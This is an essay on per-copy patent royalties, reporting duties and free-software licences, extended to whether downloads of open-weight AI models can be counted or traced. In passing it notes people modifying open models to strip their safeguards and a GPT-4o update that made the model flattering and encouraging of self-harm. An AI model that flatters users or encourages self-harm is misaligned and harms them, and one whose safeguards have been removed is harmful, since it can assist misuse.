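# Counting copies: why per-copy royalties fail on free software, and whether downloads of open-weight AI models can be tracked

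## Free software, open weights and the question of counting copies

Free software is software that anyone may run, study, change and pass on, in original or modified form, without asking permission. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. Free programs and open-weight models often have different licences, but anyone who has a copy of either can make another and give it to someone else, and the original publisher may never know. This becomes a problem when a law, a contract or a patent holder requires something for each copy, such as a fee or a record of who received it.

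### The permission to copy

Richard Stallman, a programmer, started the GNU Project in the 1980s to write a complete operating system that its users could copy and change. The usual definition of free software comes from the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, which lists four freedoms: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. Changing a program in practice requires its source code, the form in which programmers write it, so users must be able to get that too.

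People may sell copies of a free program, and companies do, but the seller cannot stop the buyer from copying the program in turn. The GNU Project remarks elsewhere that people can copy and change software more easily than chairs, sandwiches or gasoline.

Users of free software must be free to give copies to anyone anywhere, which the GNU Project takes to mean that they "do not have to ask or pay for permission to do so". They may change a program privately without mentioning that the changed version exists, and if they publish it, the licence should not require them to notify anyone in particular. They must also be free to run the program without having to communicate with the developer. A program is nonfree if its licence makes users pay for any of these freedoms, in money or in kind, or if the developer can revoke the licence when users have done nothing wrong.

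A company that sells free software may know its own customers, but it has no right to learn whom those customers supply. Some free licences also include a rule called copyleft, which forbids anyone who redistributes the program from adding restrictions that deny others the same freedoms. A redistributor bound by copyleft therefore could not impose a reporting duty on recipients.

### Copyright licences and patent licences

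All of these permissions come from the program's author, who can grant them as the copyright holder. Copyright arises automatically and covers the particular expression of a work, in this case the code as written. A patent covers an invention and may belong to someone who has never seen the program.

The Linux Foundation's *Basics*, a guide for open-source developers, explains that to get a patent, an inventor must apply to a patent office, pay a fee and show that the invention is new and not obvious. The patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use, sell and import the invention for up to 20 years from the filing date. A patent licence is the owner's permission to use the invention, and the owner may demand royalties for it.

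Stallman (2002), in *Software Patents*, a talk at the University of Cambridge, illustrated the difference between copyright and patents with a novelist who happens to write a book identical to *Gone with the Wind*. Proving that the book was written independently is a defence against a copyright claim, but independent invention is no defence against a patent claim. His software example was Compress, a 1984 data-compression program whose author had found the underlying method, LZW, in a journal. LZW was not patented at the time, but the United States issued a patent on it in 1985, and over the next few years people who distributed Compress began to receive threats. A more generous licence would not have helped them, because the program's author had no patent rights to grant.

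Programmers can sometimes work around a patent. Compress used the patented LZW method, so the GNU Project replaced it with gzip, which did the same job with an unpatented one. But the GIF image format also relied on LZW, and Stallman said in 2002 that ten years of effort had failed to move people off GIF, because browsers and websites had all settled on it. Once everyone uses a patented format or standard, a developer who wants a program to work with other people's files needs the patent holder's permission.

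A patent holder need not grant a licence, and those who do set their own terms. Stallman reported a demand for 5% of the gross sales of every spreadsheet in the United States, for a patent on the order in which a spreadsheet recalculates its cells. Other licences carry a per-copy royalty, a fee for each copy distributed. The GNU Project's *Words to Avoid (or Use with Care)* describes a fixed fee per copy as the typical arrangement when standards bodies adopt patented techniques.

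### What weights are and how they travel

An AI model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

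Weights are stored as plain data. PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a page from the makers of a widely used machine-learning library, describes a common file format that consists of a short header followed by raw numbers, with no executable content. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, designed it to replace an older format that could run hidden code on a user's machine. To use a model, a person loads the file into ordinary software that does the arithmetic. Having no code to run makes the file safer, but it also means the file cannot transmit its location or a count of its copies. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, model and dataset files are typically gigabytes or larger, and a few reach terabytes, which slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

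A developer can let the public use a model while keeping its weights private. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another. The developer's servers return the answers, and the weights stay on those servers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights as a file that users can download.

Open-weight models are often not free software, though many people call them "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers usually withhold the training code and data, and that Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences. Anyone with a copy of free software has the ability and the legal right to make another, but someone with a copy of a restrictively licensed model is certain to have only the ability. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report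 from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, doubt that such licences are very effective. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit prohibition. For counting copies, then, the technical ability to copy probably matters more than the wording of the licence.

Many people get weights from a host, a site that stores them and lets the public download them. Hugging Face is the central one, and Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models there in 2025. A download starts when the user's computer requests a file at a given address. For large files, Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a link to a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that store copies of the same file so users can download it from one nearby.

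The host can log each request, but one download may generate dozens of requests, because a model may consist of many files in several formats. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company therefore counts only requests for a chosen set of files, so that a single download of a ten-part model is not counted as ten.

After the download, the host cannot see what happens to the file. The user can put it on a colleague's computer or a portable disk, or upload it to another site. A copy offered by someone other than the original publisher is called a mirror. Requests to the mirror go into its operator's logs, if the operator keeps any.

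Peer-to-peer sharing does not need a central server to supply the file. In BitTorrent, for example, the person sharing a file divides it into small pieces and publishes a short description that includes a checksum for each piece. The checksum is computed from the piece's contents and will not match if anyone has altered them. Someone who wants the file uses the description to find people who have all or part of it, either through a tracker (a server that lists their addresses but holds none of the file) or through a directory that the participants' computers maintain together.

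The newcomer's program then fetches different pieces from different people and checks each piece against its checksum. It offers the pieces it has to others while it collects the rest. The original sharer can switch off the computer once the other participants hold every piece between them, and the file stays available for as long as they do. No single machine handles all the transfers, so none has a complete log of them.

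### The claim, and four reasons to track copies

Free-software advocates conclude that nobody can pay a fee or send a notice for each copy of a free program, because everyone who has the program may copy it and no distributor knows how many copies exist. A licence that required recipients to report their copies might produce the number, but the program would no longer be free software.

In a talk on software patents, preserved on a mailing list of the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), the speaker said that even a royalty of a millionth of a euro per copy would be impossible to pay. Kuhn (2001), then vice president of the Free Software Foundation, made a similar objection when the consortium that sets web standards proposed to allow royalty-bearing patents in them. He wrote that free-software developers have "no way to count or even find everyone who receives a copy". Counting and finding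 are separate tasks. A publisher might know that a thousand people have a copy without knowing who they are, or know two hundred of them by name without knowing the total.

The question about open weights is whether download logs and identity checks run into the same limits. This is now a practical question, as legislators in 2025 and 2026 have considered what to require of publishers and hosts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers often struggle to follow where models go and how people use them. A rule that requires "tracking" might aim to count every copy, identify the recipients, charge them, or reach them later with a warning or a recall.

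A count gives the total number of copies without identifying who has them. OpenAI might want one for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025, to see how widely people have adopted the model. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. That figure measures traffic at one host, and Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* cautions that the site's standard download figures are not deduplicated by user, so one person who downloads a model five times can add five to the total.

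Before opening an account, banks verify the customer's identity through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. The same check can identify who receives an AI model. Casper and colleagues point out that a company offering a closed model through an API can run a KYC check and then keep monitoring for misuse, because every request passes through its servers. For published weights, the nearest equivalent is a host that asks for a name and institution before allowing a download, for example of a model trained on virus genomes.

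Charging for copies requires knowing how much is owed and who owes it. A phone manufacturer that owes a patent holder a fixed sum per handset can look up how many handsets left the factory and pay. The two may disagree about the rate, but they can agree on the number of handsets. *Breaks common software distribution models*, an entry on the wiki of the campaign group End Software Patents, argues that per-unit royalties are always workable for hardware, because every unit costs money to make and the maker is in business to recover that money.

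Reaching people later means being able to warn them, send them a corrected version or take the product back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version without having to contact users, because the model ran on its own servers. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosts can take a model down, but copies already stored or posted elsewhere remain, and the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will install an update.

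Whether tracking can work may well depend on which of these purposes it serves. A developer who owes a royalty on every copy needs a complete count, because each missed copy means an unpaid debt, while a researcher studying adoption can tolerate a large error. An investigator looking into one misused model may need only one name, not a total. Someone issuing a warning can announce it publicly without a list of recipients, but may never learn how many of them read it.

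## Why a royalty on each copy cannot be paid on freely copied software

Stallman (2009), in *The Danger of Software Patents*, a talk in Wellington, New Zealand, argued that free-software developers cannot pay even a tiny royalty on each copy because they cannot count the copies. At a millionth of a dollar per copy, he guessed, he might owe perhaps 50 dollars and have enough in his pocket to pay it, but he could not tell whether he owed 50 or 49.

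At that rate 50 dollars would pay for 50 million copies, so the expense is not the difficulty in this example. Advocates usually combine the unknown count with three other claims: people who give a program away earn nothing on each copy from which to pay a fee, the program's licence forbids them to pass the charge on to recipients, and nobody can police private copying. Any of these can be true where the others are false, and which terms a patent holder would have to change to accommodate free software depends on which of them hold.

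### How many copies there are

Suppose a distributor's server sends out D = 10,000 copies of a program and logs every one correctly. Some recipients then make copies for other people, who may do the same. Let m be the average number of further copies that people make directly from each copy. The original recipients make mD copies, the next group makes m²D, and so on. If m is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total settles at a finite number:

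N = D + mD + m²D + … = D / (1 − m)

With a royalty of ten cents a copy, the distributor's position looks like this:

| Further copies per copy (m) | Copies in the distributor's log | Copies in all (N) | Royalty at $0.10 a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 20,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 |

The log is the same in every row because the extra copies came from other people's machines, so better logging would not help. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and copying stops only when everyone who wants the program has it.

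The distributor could try to estimate m, perhaps by surveying users, but small errors in m change the total most for the programs that people share most. Raising m from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 400 copies to the total, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about 11,000, which is more than the entire log. The formula is also crude because it applies one average to every round of copying and includes copies that people have since deleted. A more realistic model would need information about what users do that the server does not record.

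A distributor who doesn't know the number of copies could still cover the royalty by deliberately paying too much, but this works only when the rate is tiny. At a millionth of a dollar per copy, $100 would cover 100 million copies, and $8,000 would cover a copy for each of the roughly eight billion people alive. At ten cents per copy, covering everyone would cost $800 million.

A patent holder could also set a maximum fee. End Software Patents' *FRAND* calls this impractical for two reasons. First, the maximum would almost surely be more than someone who gives a program away could pay. Second, the licence would have to define what the maximum covers, which is very difficult without restricting later changes to the program. Developers reuse code from one free program in another, so after a few years part of the covered program may be in a different one, and the patent holder could reasonably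 ask whether that requires a new fee.

A patent licence could charge the distributor only for the copies that its own server sends out. The distributor would then count 10,000 copies in its log and pay $1,000, and m would no longer matter. But the payment would cover only those 10,000 copies. End Software Patents points out that many common ways of distributing software become impossible if a patent licence covers direct recipients but does not let them copy and redistribute the software.

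If the patent licence covers later copies and charges for them, the distributor cannot calculate what it owes. The patent holder can make the royalty calculable by leaving those copies out, but then recipients cannot safely use the rights that the program's own licence gives them. This argument is stronger than the claim that nobody can count the copies, because it applies even to a distributor with perfect records.

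### No income from a free copy

Even if every copy could be counted, a volunteer who gives the program away would have no income from it to pay the royalty. At ten cents a copy, giving away 10,000 copies would create a debt of $1,000, and ten times as many copies would mean ten times the debt, still with no income. A manufacturer would add the ten cents to its price. A distributor of free software can try that too, but has to compete with buyers who give away the same program.

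A fixed sum instead of a per-copy royalty would remove the need to count copies, but Stallman put typical sums at around US$100,000. He argued that people can develop free software without money, as many do, but cannot make such large payments.

This objection applies equally to a nonfree program that its author gives away, and End Software Patents lists such programs among those that per-copy terms may exclude. It does not apply to a company that sells free software at a profit. It is also weak against Stallman's own figure of a millionth of a dollar per copy, which a volunteer with a popular program could probably afford.

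### What the licences forbid

Many free programs carry the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence from the Free Software Foundation whose terms directly obstruct royalties. *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991) lets a distributor charge for the physical act of transferring a copy, but section 2(b) requires anyone who publishes a work derived from the program to license the whole of it "at no charge to all third parties". Under section 6, each recipient automatically receives a licence from the original licensor, and the distributor may not add restrictions.

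Section 7 of the GPL does not excuse distributors from its terms when they have conflicting obligations, such as those from a court order or a patent settlement. A distributor who cannot satisfy both the GPL and those obligations may not distribute the program at all. The section gives the example of a patent licence that "would not permit royalty-free redistribution" by everyone who receives copies "directly or indirectly" through the distributor.

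Suppose the distributor who paid $1,000 for 10,000 copies sends one to Alice, who wants to make a copy for Bob. The patent holder is entitled to charge her ten cents for that copy. Because Alice cannot redistribute the program royalty-free, the distributor should not have sent it to her, even though it had paid everything it owed. Section 7 also covers indirect recipients, so the same would be true if the patent holder charged Bob, but not Alice, for passing the program on.

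According to the preamble to version 2, the Free Software Foundation feared that redistributors would obtain patent licences individually and so make a free program proprietary in effect. If only one company had permission to use the patent, everyone else would have to get the program from that company, whatever the copyright licence allowed. The foundation therefore accepts only patent licences that let everyone use the patent freely.

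A patent holder might fairly answer that free-software developers created this part of the problem by choosing a licence that does not let a distributor pay for only its own copies and continue distributing. Permissive free licences such as the MIT licence, which let people redistribute a program on almost any terms, have no equivalent of section 7, so a distributor can buy a patent licence for its own copies without breaching the copyright licence. Its recipients would still need the patent holder's permission to copy the program, however, so they would have little practical freedom to redistribute it.

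Version 2 of the GPL does not expressly grant patent rights. According to End Software Patents' *GNU General Public License Version 2*, sections 6 and 7 imply a patent licence from the distributor to recipients. Stallman and the lawyer Dan Ravicher judged this sufficient in the United States, but others have questioned whether it would work in the United Kingdom.

Version 3, from 2007, is more explicit. Section 10 of the GNU Project's published text bars a distributor from imposing "a license fee, royalty, or other charge" for exercising the rights that the licence grants. Under section 11, each contributor gives recipients a royalty-free, worldwide patent licence for its own version of the program. Section 12 keeps the old rule about conflicting obligations and adds an example. Someone who has agreed to collect a royalty from recipients for further distribution must stop distributing the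 program.

Version 3 is more lenient in one respect. A company may knowingly rely on a patent licence that its recipients do not share, provided that anyone can get the source code free of charge from a public server. Otherwise, the company can make the source available in this way, give up the benefit of the patent licence, or arrange to extend that licence to later recipients. So a distributor with its own patent licence is not automatically in breach, as long as it doesn't restrict what recipients may do.

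Debian is a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system from thousands of programs. To be accepted, a program must meet Debian's Free Software Guidelines, the first of which requires the program's licence to let anyone sell it or give it away as part of a larger collection, without a royalty or other fee for the sale. A developer who tried to recover a patent royalty through the program's licence would violate both this guideline and the GPL.

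### Private copying

A distributor who wanted to collect from later recipients would first have to find them. Under version 2, the distributor has no duty to make third parties comply with the licence, and nobody has to sign anything to get a copy. Version 3 adds that a person may receive and run a program without accepting the licence, even if a peer-to-peer download involves incidental copying. Most users therefore never promise the distributor anything that could become a duty to report copies.

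Publishers of proprietary software cannot track private copying either, but they can pay royalties on the copies they sell and treat the rest as infringement, for which somebody else is responsible. A free-software distributor has given everyone permission to copy and expects them to do so. Unrecorded copies are therefore part of normal distribution, and the distributor cannot easily exclude them from the royalty count as infringement.

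A patent holder might not care about people who copy a program for a friend, and could instead pursue companies that install it on thousands of machines. Because homes are hard to police, nobody could collect a royalty on every copy, but a patent holder could still collect a good deal of money from the users who are easiest to find.

### Terms that would work

A royalty of r per copy on N copies creates a debt of r × N. If r is zero, the debt is zero for any N, so nobody needs to count copies to calculate it. Eben Moglen, a law professor at Columbia and general counsel of the Free Software Foundation, asked for a zero royalty in a 2001 letter to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Moglen (2001) wrote that if web standards had to include patents at all, the patent holders should license them on terms compatible with section 7 of the GPL, so that developers could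 use them "without royalty or recordkeeping obligations". The exemption from recordkeeping matters because a patent licence may also require the distributor to report how many units it has shipped, and a zero fee would not by itself cancel that duty.

A single payment can also work, because the distributor owes a fixed sum, F, which again does not depend on N. To be compatible with section 7, the payment must cover everyone who receives the program, directly or indirectly, and let them redistribute it without further payment. It must also cover modified versions, or recipients would be free to change the program only until they made a change that mattered to the patent holder.

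The payment has to be worldwide because a patent applies only where it has been granted, while anyone may copy a free program across borders. If the distributor paid for the United States alone, a recipient in Germany might still face a claim under a German patent. Section 8 of version 2 of the GPL offers a cruder solution, which lets the original copyright holder exclude countries where patents or copyrighted interfaces restrict the program.

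A lump sum on these terms solves the counting problem, the licence conflict and the need to police users, but someone must still pay it. FSFE's *Why is FRAND bad for Free Software?* objects that only large corporations with legal departments can negotiate such deals, which leaves out individual programmers and small firms. A company that pays for everyone also buys permission for its competitors, so each company may prefer to wait for another to pay. Patent holders and distributors have nonetheless made deals with fixed or capped payments.

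### The dispute over web standards

In August 2001 W3C proposed a patent policy that would have allowed royalties on web standards. Under the draft (W3C 2001), which had been in preparation since October 1999, each working group would choose between licences free of charge and licences on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms (RAND, or FRAND when "fair" is added). RAND terms could include royalties, and audits where fees were due.

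The draft recorded a disagreement among its writers. Some thought the web would follow telecommunications and consumer electronics, which had flourished on patented standards with royalties. Others replied that the web industry was far too decentralised to copy those industries' licensing methods, and that even reasonable terms might hinder the kind of development that had built the web.

On 30 September, the last day for public comments, a commentary on the website Linux Today drew developers' attention to the proposal, and a great deal of criticism followed, according to InternetNews' *W3C Extends Comment Period on Patent Policy*. Moglen sent his letter the same day. Kuhn wrote in October to ask W3C to require worldwide, royalty-free licences for free software.

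Several critics objected to the word "non-discriminatory". Almeida (2001) wrote in a comment to W3C that the only reasonable fee for free software is $0, but that a patent holder who charged one developer $0 and another $5 would seem to be discriminating. The GNU Project concedes that per-copy licences do not discriminate against any specific person, but says they discriminate against the free-software community and suggests calling them "uniform fee only". Both sides have a point, because the same ten-cent fee adds little to the price of software that is sold but is impossible for a developer who charges nothing.

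The objection about counting seems to have played only a small part in the protest. W3C's *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001), an unfinished summary of the comments, links hundreds of messages to broad complaints, such as harm to open-source developers, a fragmented web, and standards that would serve big business. It lists two messages under the concern that a royalty might be due on distribution, with the GPL as the example. A few correspondents supported RAND, and one said companies have to recover their research investment.

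Companies also disagreed. IBM defended RAND licensing, arguing that it let technical experts work together without being burdened by patent issues. Hewlett-Packard replied that the prospect of negotiating royalties later was itself an unacceptable burden. It had already withdrawn as a co-submitter of one proposed standard, the Web Services Description Language, because the other authors would not make it royalty-free.

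Daniel Weitzner, who answered for the policy at W3C, noted in Slashdot's *W3C's RAND Point Man Responds* the prediction that RAND standards would have no open-source implementations, and agreed that this would affect how widely people used them. Even a standards body that doesn't care whether volunteers can pay royalties would find it hard to ignore a standard that much of the web's software leaves out.

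W3C gave way and revised its draft, dropping the RAND option and calling on all working group participants to commit to royalty-free licensing, though InternetNews' *W3C Removes RAND From Patent Policy* reported that the policy group was still considering whether to allow RAND in some form. In March 2002, Stallman called the reversal a victory and thought it was the first such decision by any standards body. W3C's *Patent Policy* (2003) took effect that May, and its stated goal was to ensure that people could implement W3C standards royalty-free.

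That settled the price but not the conflict with the GPL. Weitzner had asked Moglen in 2001 whether the draft's royalty-free option was consistent with the GPL, and the Free Software Foundation eventually answered that it was not. *FSF's Position on W3 Consortium “Royalty-Free” Patent Policy* (2003) welcomed the policy as a significant step but objected to a loophole that let patent holders limit a free licence to a particular field of use. If a holder licensed a patent only for displaying web pages, a programmer who moved the relevant code from a browser into a video editor would lose the permission, although the GPL allows exactly that kind of reuse. A distributor therefore could not satisfy both licences, even with no royalty to pay and no copies to count.

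FSFE, a European campaign group, traces royalty-bearing standards to the telecommunications sector and argues that they do not suit software, where developers reuse and redistribute one another's work. It also objects to individual licences because they would force everyone who redistributes a modified version to contact the patent holder. It proposes that standards bodies accept a licence as FRAND only if it is compatible with the GPL.

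### Commercial distributors can count their sales

A patent holder could reply that much free software comes from companies, which keep accounts. A firm that sells boxed copies, or devices with a free program inside, knows how many it has sold and can include the royalty in the price, as makers of phones and video players do. On this view, volunteers could be excused because they cannot pay, but that would be no reason to excuse a profitable company.

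This reply is right about the company's own sales, because the company knows how many copies it sells and earns income from them. The free-software side has implicitly accepted this. In 2006 Microsoft made a patent agreement with Novell, which sold a version of the GNU/Linux operating system. The GNU Project reported that Microsoft soon began telling users of free software that it would not sue them for patent infringement as long as they got the software from a vendor that was paying Microsoft. The GNU Project regarded this as an attempt to collect royalties on free software.

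Version 3 of the GPL, released in 2007, has a clause against such deals. Under section 11, a company may not distribute a program if it pays another software distributor "based on the extent of your activity of conveying the work" and its customers get a patent licence that restricts or does not cover their GPL rights. The drafters evidently believed that commercial distributors could measure their distribution well enough to pay by volume, since otherwise the clause would have had nothing to forbid.

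A royalty on each copy the vendor sells does not cover the copies that customers make. A customer who buys one copy may lawfully install it on a hundred machines and give it to a supplier, while the vendor's accounts show a single sale. If the patent licence covers only the customer, section 7 of GPL version 2 forbids the vendor to distribute the software. If the licence covers everyone who later gets a copy, the patent holder is in effect accepting a payment based on sales for permission that covers far more than the copies sold. Some patent holders may be content with that, but the payment is no longer a royalty on each copy.

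The clause in version 3 applies only when the company receiving the payments is in the business of distributing software, so a firm that only licenses patents seems to fall outside it. The clause also exempts agreements made before 28 March 2007, so Novell could keep distributing programs under the new licence.

The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) describes that exemption as mainly tactical. Microsoft had acquired coupons for Novell's system that had no expiry date, and was passing them on to customers. Under another part of section 11, a company that arranges for the distribution of a program and gives a patent licence to some recipients automatically gives it to all. The foundation expected that once Novell's system included programs under version 3, each coupon would make Microsoft a participant in distributing them, and so extend its patent promise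 to everyone who later received them.

One correspondent in the W3C dispute suggested as a compromise that patent holders could charge either nothing or a percentage. If the percentage were a share of sales revenue, a company could calculate what it owed from its accounts, and a volunteer who gave copies away would owe nothing. Nobody would have to count copies or pay a royalty without income from sales. The arrangement would still conflict with version 2 of the GPL, because any recipient who sold copies would owe the royalty, and section 7 requires that every recipient be free to redistribute without one.

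## Duties to report copies, and duties to report a release

A licence can charge nothing and still require people to report what they do with a program. Not knowing the number of copies is less of a problem for such a duty than for a royalty, because the licence could require each person to report only their own copying or changes, and nobody would need to know the total. Free-software developers reject these duties for other reasons, which contributors to Debian's legal mailing list expressed in 2002 as two thought experiments.

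### The castaway and the dissident

A licence fails the Desert Island test if people with no outside contact could not obey it. The test arose from a discussion of the text editor Vim, whose licence let the maintainer ask other people for their changes. Thomas Bushnell, quoted on the Debian Wiki, imagined a group on an island who share the program among themselves. If the maintainer flew over and dropped a message demanding their changes, they would know about the duty but be unable to comply. A duty to report therefore fails the test even if it applies only on request.

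The Dissident test concerns people who could send a report but would be in danger if they did. The *DFSG and Software License FAQ (Draft)*, a guide to how Debian judges licences, describes a dissident in a totalitarian state who wants to share a modified program with others. The government must not learn who changed it, what the changes are, or even that anyone has it. Any duty to send the source code to anyone but the program's recipients would put the dissident at risk. *How the tests link to the DFSG* (MJR, 2008) traces the test to a discussion of Mixmaster, an anonymous email program, where it served as a reason to reject forced submission and forced identification.

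Better communications would solve only the castaway's problem. A satellite link would let the castaway send changes to the Vim maintainer, but it would give the dissident another way to get caught. An anonymous reporting system might protect the dissident, but the castaway would have no way to reach it.

The FAQ applies the tests to terms that authors have wanted to use. A free licence cannot require users to send the author a postcard or their bug fixes, though the author may ask for either. It also cannot require users to watch a website for updates, partly because someone with 400 such programs would have to watch 400 sites. A free licence therefore cannot guarantee that a warning will reach people who already have a copy.

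Moen (2007), in *Question on OSD #5*, pointed out that the tests and the FAQ have no role in governing Debian, and called them the personal views of several people who post to the mailing list. According to the FAQ itself, the tests are not the final word, and a program could fail one as currently worded and still be free software.

A more serious objection, from Kellogg (2008) in *Desert island test*, is that the same reasoning would rule out licences that Debian accepts. He imagined a lunatic who threatens to kill anyone who distributes GPL software with its source code. The GPL requires distributors to supply the source, so a person under this threat cannot safely comply, but nobody would conclude that the GPL is nonfree. In Kellogg's view, the obstacle is the person's situation, and Debian need not ensure that a licence suits every user's situation.

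Steve Langasek, another participant, replied that the tests represent circumstances that affect millions or billions of people. Parts of Africa and Asia have local networks but no internet access, he argued, and people there should not have to choose between obeying a licence and adapting a program to their needs. He added that the GPL does not require anyone to tell the lunatic what they are distributing. But he admitted that he saw no clear line between the duties that Debian rejects and the GPL's source requirement, which he called a minimal, necessary evil. Kellogg shared his aims but doubted that Debian's guidelines required them.

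The line seems clearer for reporting duties than Langasek allowed. Someone who gives a friend a program is already in contact with that friend and can hand over the source code at the same time. Reporting to the author means contacting someone who had no part in the exchange, which the castaway cannot do and the dissident has reason to fear.

The argument came up again in 2012, when Osamu Aoki, a Debian developer, complained that people had used the Dissident test to reject many packages around 2003. Link (2012), in *"Dissident test" has been proven wrong and should not be used*, answered that the same people could have rejected those packages by quoting the guidelines. He thought the tests helped people separate real problems from theoretical ones.

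### Apple's notice and Microsoft's signature

Apple (1999) included a reporting duty in version 1.0 of its Apple Public Source License, dated 16 March 1999. Under section 2.2(c), anyone who deployed a modified version had to "notify Apple and other third parties" of how to obtain the changes, by filling in a form on Apple's website. Section 1.3 defined deployment to include any use within a business except research and development. A firm that altered Apple's code to run its own payroll would have had to publish the changes and tell Apple, even if it gave no copies to anyone outside the firm.

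Apple required a notice for each modified version rather than each copy, so people who passed on its code unchanged had nothing to report. A company could easily have kept track of its own versions. But a castaway could not submit a web form, and a dissident who submitted one would be telling Apple about changes meant to stay secret.

Apple's *APSL 1.1*, issued on 19 April 1999, replaced the duty to notify Apple with a duty to "inform others", but people still had to do this through a form on Apple's site. Version 2.0, from 2003, has no such form. It requires anyone who supplies a modified version to outsiders to make its source code available either to those recipients or to the public. The Free Software Foundation had rejected the earlier versions but accepted version 2.0 as a free-software licence.

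Microsoft proposed a different kind of duty in 2004, in a patent licence for Sender ID, a method of checking whether an email came from the domain shown as its sender. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, was considering the method. Microsoft had patent applications pending on part of it and promised never to charge a royalty.

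The licence for an earlier version of the technology had also required a signature from any vendor who bundled a licensee's software. Datamation's *Microsoft Tweaks Sender ID Deal for Open Source* reported that Microsoft removed this clause in August 2004 and clarified that end users did not have to sign anything. The terms were less clear for people who redistributed the software, and they argued about them on the working group's mailing list under subject lines beginning with "DEPLOY".

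Sendmail, a company that made mail-server software, had helped Microsoft with the licence. Sendmail explained in *DEPLOY* (2004) that licensees could not pass their patent rights on to others, so anyone who redistributed the code would need to fax Microsoft a signed licence of their own. Makers of operating systems routinely included Sendmail's program, and other companies built those systems into their products. Each would need "another layer of patent licenses, and so on down the tree". Sendmail still recommended that the working group go ahead, because it thought the technology was promising and the need to fight email fraud was urgent.

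Microsoft read the signing requirement more narrowly. In a reply to the thread *Sendmail releases open source Sender ID milter for testing* (2004), its representative wrote that nobody had to sign while the patents were still pending, and that distributors who passed on a branded, licensed version would not need to sign separately. Ryan (2004), a participant on the list, concluded that people who wrote implementations would have to sign but users would not. So not every distributor had to sign, although Microsoft wanted the source code to include a notice that anyone wishing to rebrand or redistribute it should contact the company directly.

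Lawrence Rosen, general counsel of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, objected that the distinction between users and distributors was a fiction, because anyone who receives free software may become a distributor. He also objected that Microsoft would learn about its competitors' plans from the signatures, and wrote that no open-source licence "can be conditioned on informing Microsoft of anything at all". Stallman had made the same point in July, in *Sender-ID and free software* (2004).

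Sendmail cited an awkward passage from Rosen's own book, which says that W3C's royalty-free terms also require each licensee, in theory, to get a licence from the patent owner, but that "in practice hardly anybody does". A duty that almost everyone ignores may do little harm if the patent holder has promised a licence to anyone who asks. But a project that promises its users the legal right to redistribute everything it ships would be uncomfortable relying on this.

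Shewmaker (2004) applied Debian's tests to each clause of the Sender ID licence. The requirement to sign a separate agreement failed the Desert Island test, and a clause that made the existence of each agreement effectively public failed the Dissident test. Hallam-Baker (2004) replied that Shewmaker had confused a patent licence with a copyright licence, since Debian's guideline on additional licences concerns the rights attached to the program. He also found the talk of dissidents offensive, having spent time with real ones in totalitarian states. The two kinds of licence are separate, but a person who needs both must still comply with a reporting duty that appears only in the patent licence.

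On 2 September, the Apache Software Foundation announced in *DEPLOY* (2004) that its email projects would not implement Sender ID on these terms, and Debian followed two days later with its own *DEPLOY* (2004). Cover Pages (2004), a chronicle of the dispute, records that AOL withdrew its support in mid-September and that the IETF announced the end of the working group on 22 September. The licence was only part of the reason for closing the group. The closing notice mostly describes technical disagreements, and adds that licensing questions had made the options harder to assess.

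In October 2006 Microsoft put Sender ID under its Open Specification Promise, which irrevocably lets anyone use the covered technology free of charge (Microsoft, 2006). In *Microsoft Opens Access to Its Sender ID Spec* (Galli, 2006), a Microsoft executive said people could now implement and modify it without signing an agreement. According to Microsoft, more than five million domain holders had already adopted the method, so the old terms had evidently not deterred everyone. But Apache and Debian had lacked terms that covered later recipients without Microsoft having to know who they were, and the promise provided such terms.

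### A licence text that travels with the copy

Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 also require a notice, but nobody has to send it anywhere. Whoever redistributes the program must include the licence text and the copyright notice with the copy. A castaway can do this by leaving two files in place, and a dissident can do it without contacting anyone outside the group. The duty is the same however many copies are made, since each copy carries its own notice.

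Publishers of AI models and datasets often leave out the license text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, started with the records of 1.9 million Hugging Face models in August 2025. They kept models that at least one user had "liked", and the models they descended from, and traced them back to the datasets their developers reported using. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for applications that load the models. This gave them 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application.

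The licence check covered the 28,724 chains in which the publishers had labelled the dataset, model and application as MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. A scanning program looked for at least 90% of the full licence text and for a copyright notice naming someone.

| Labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
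| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

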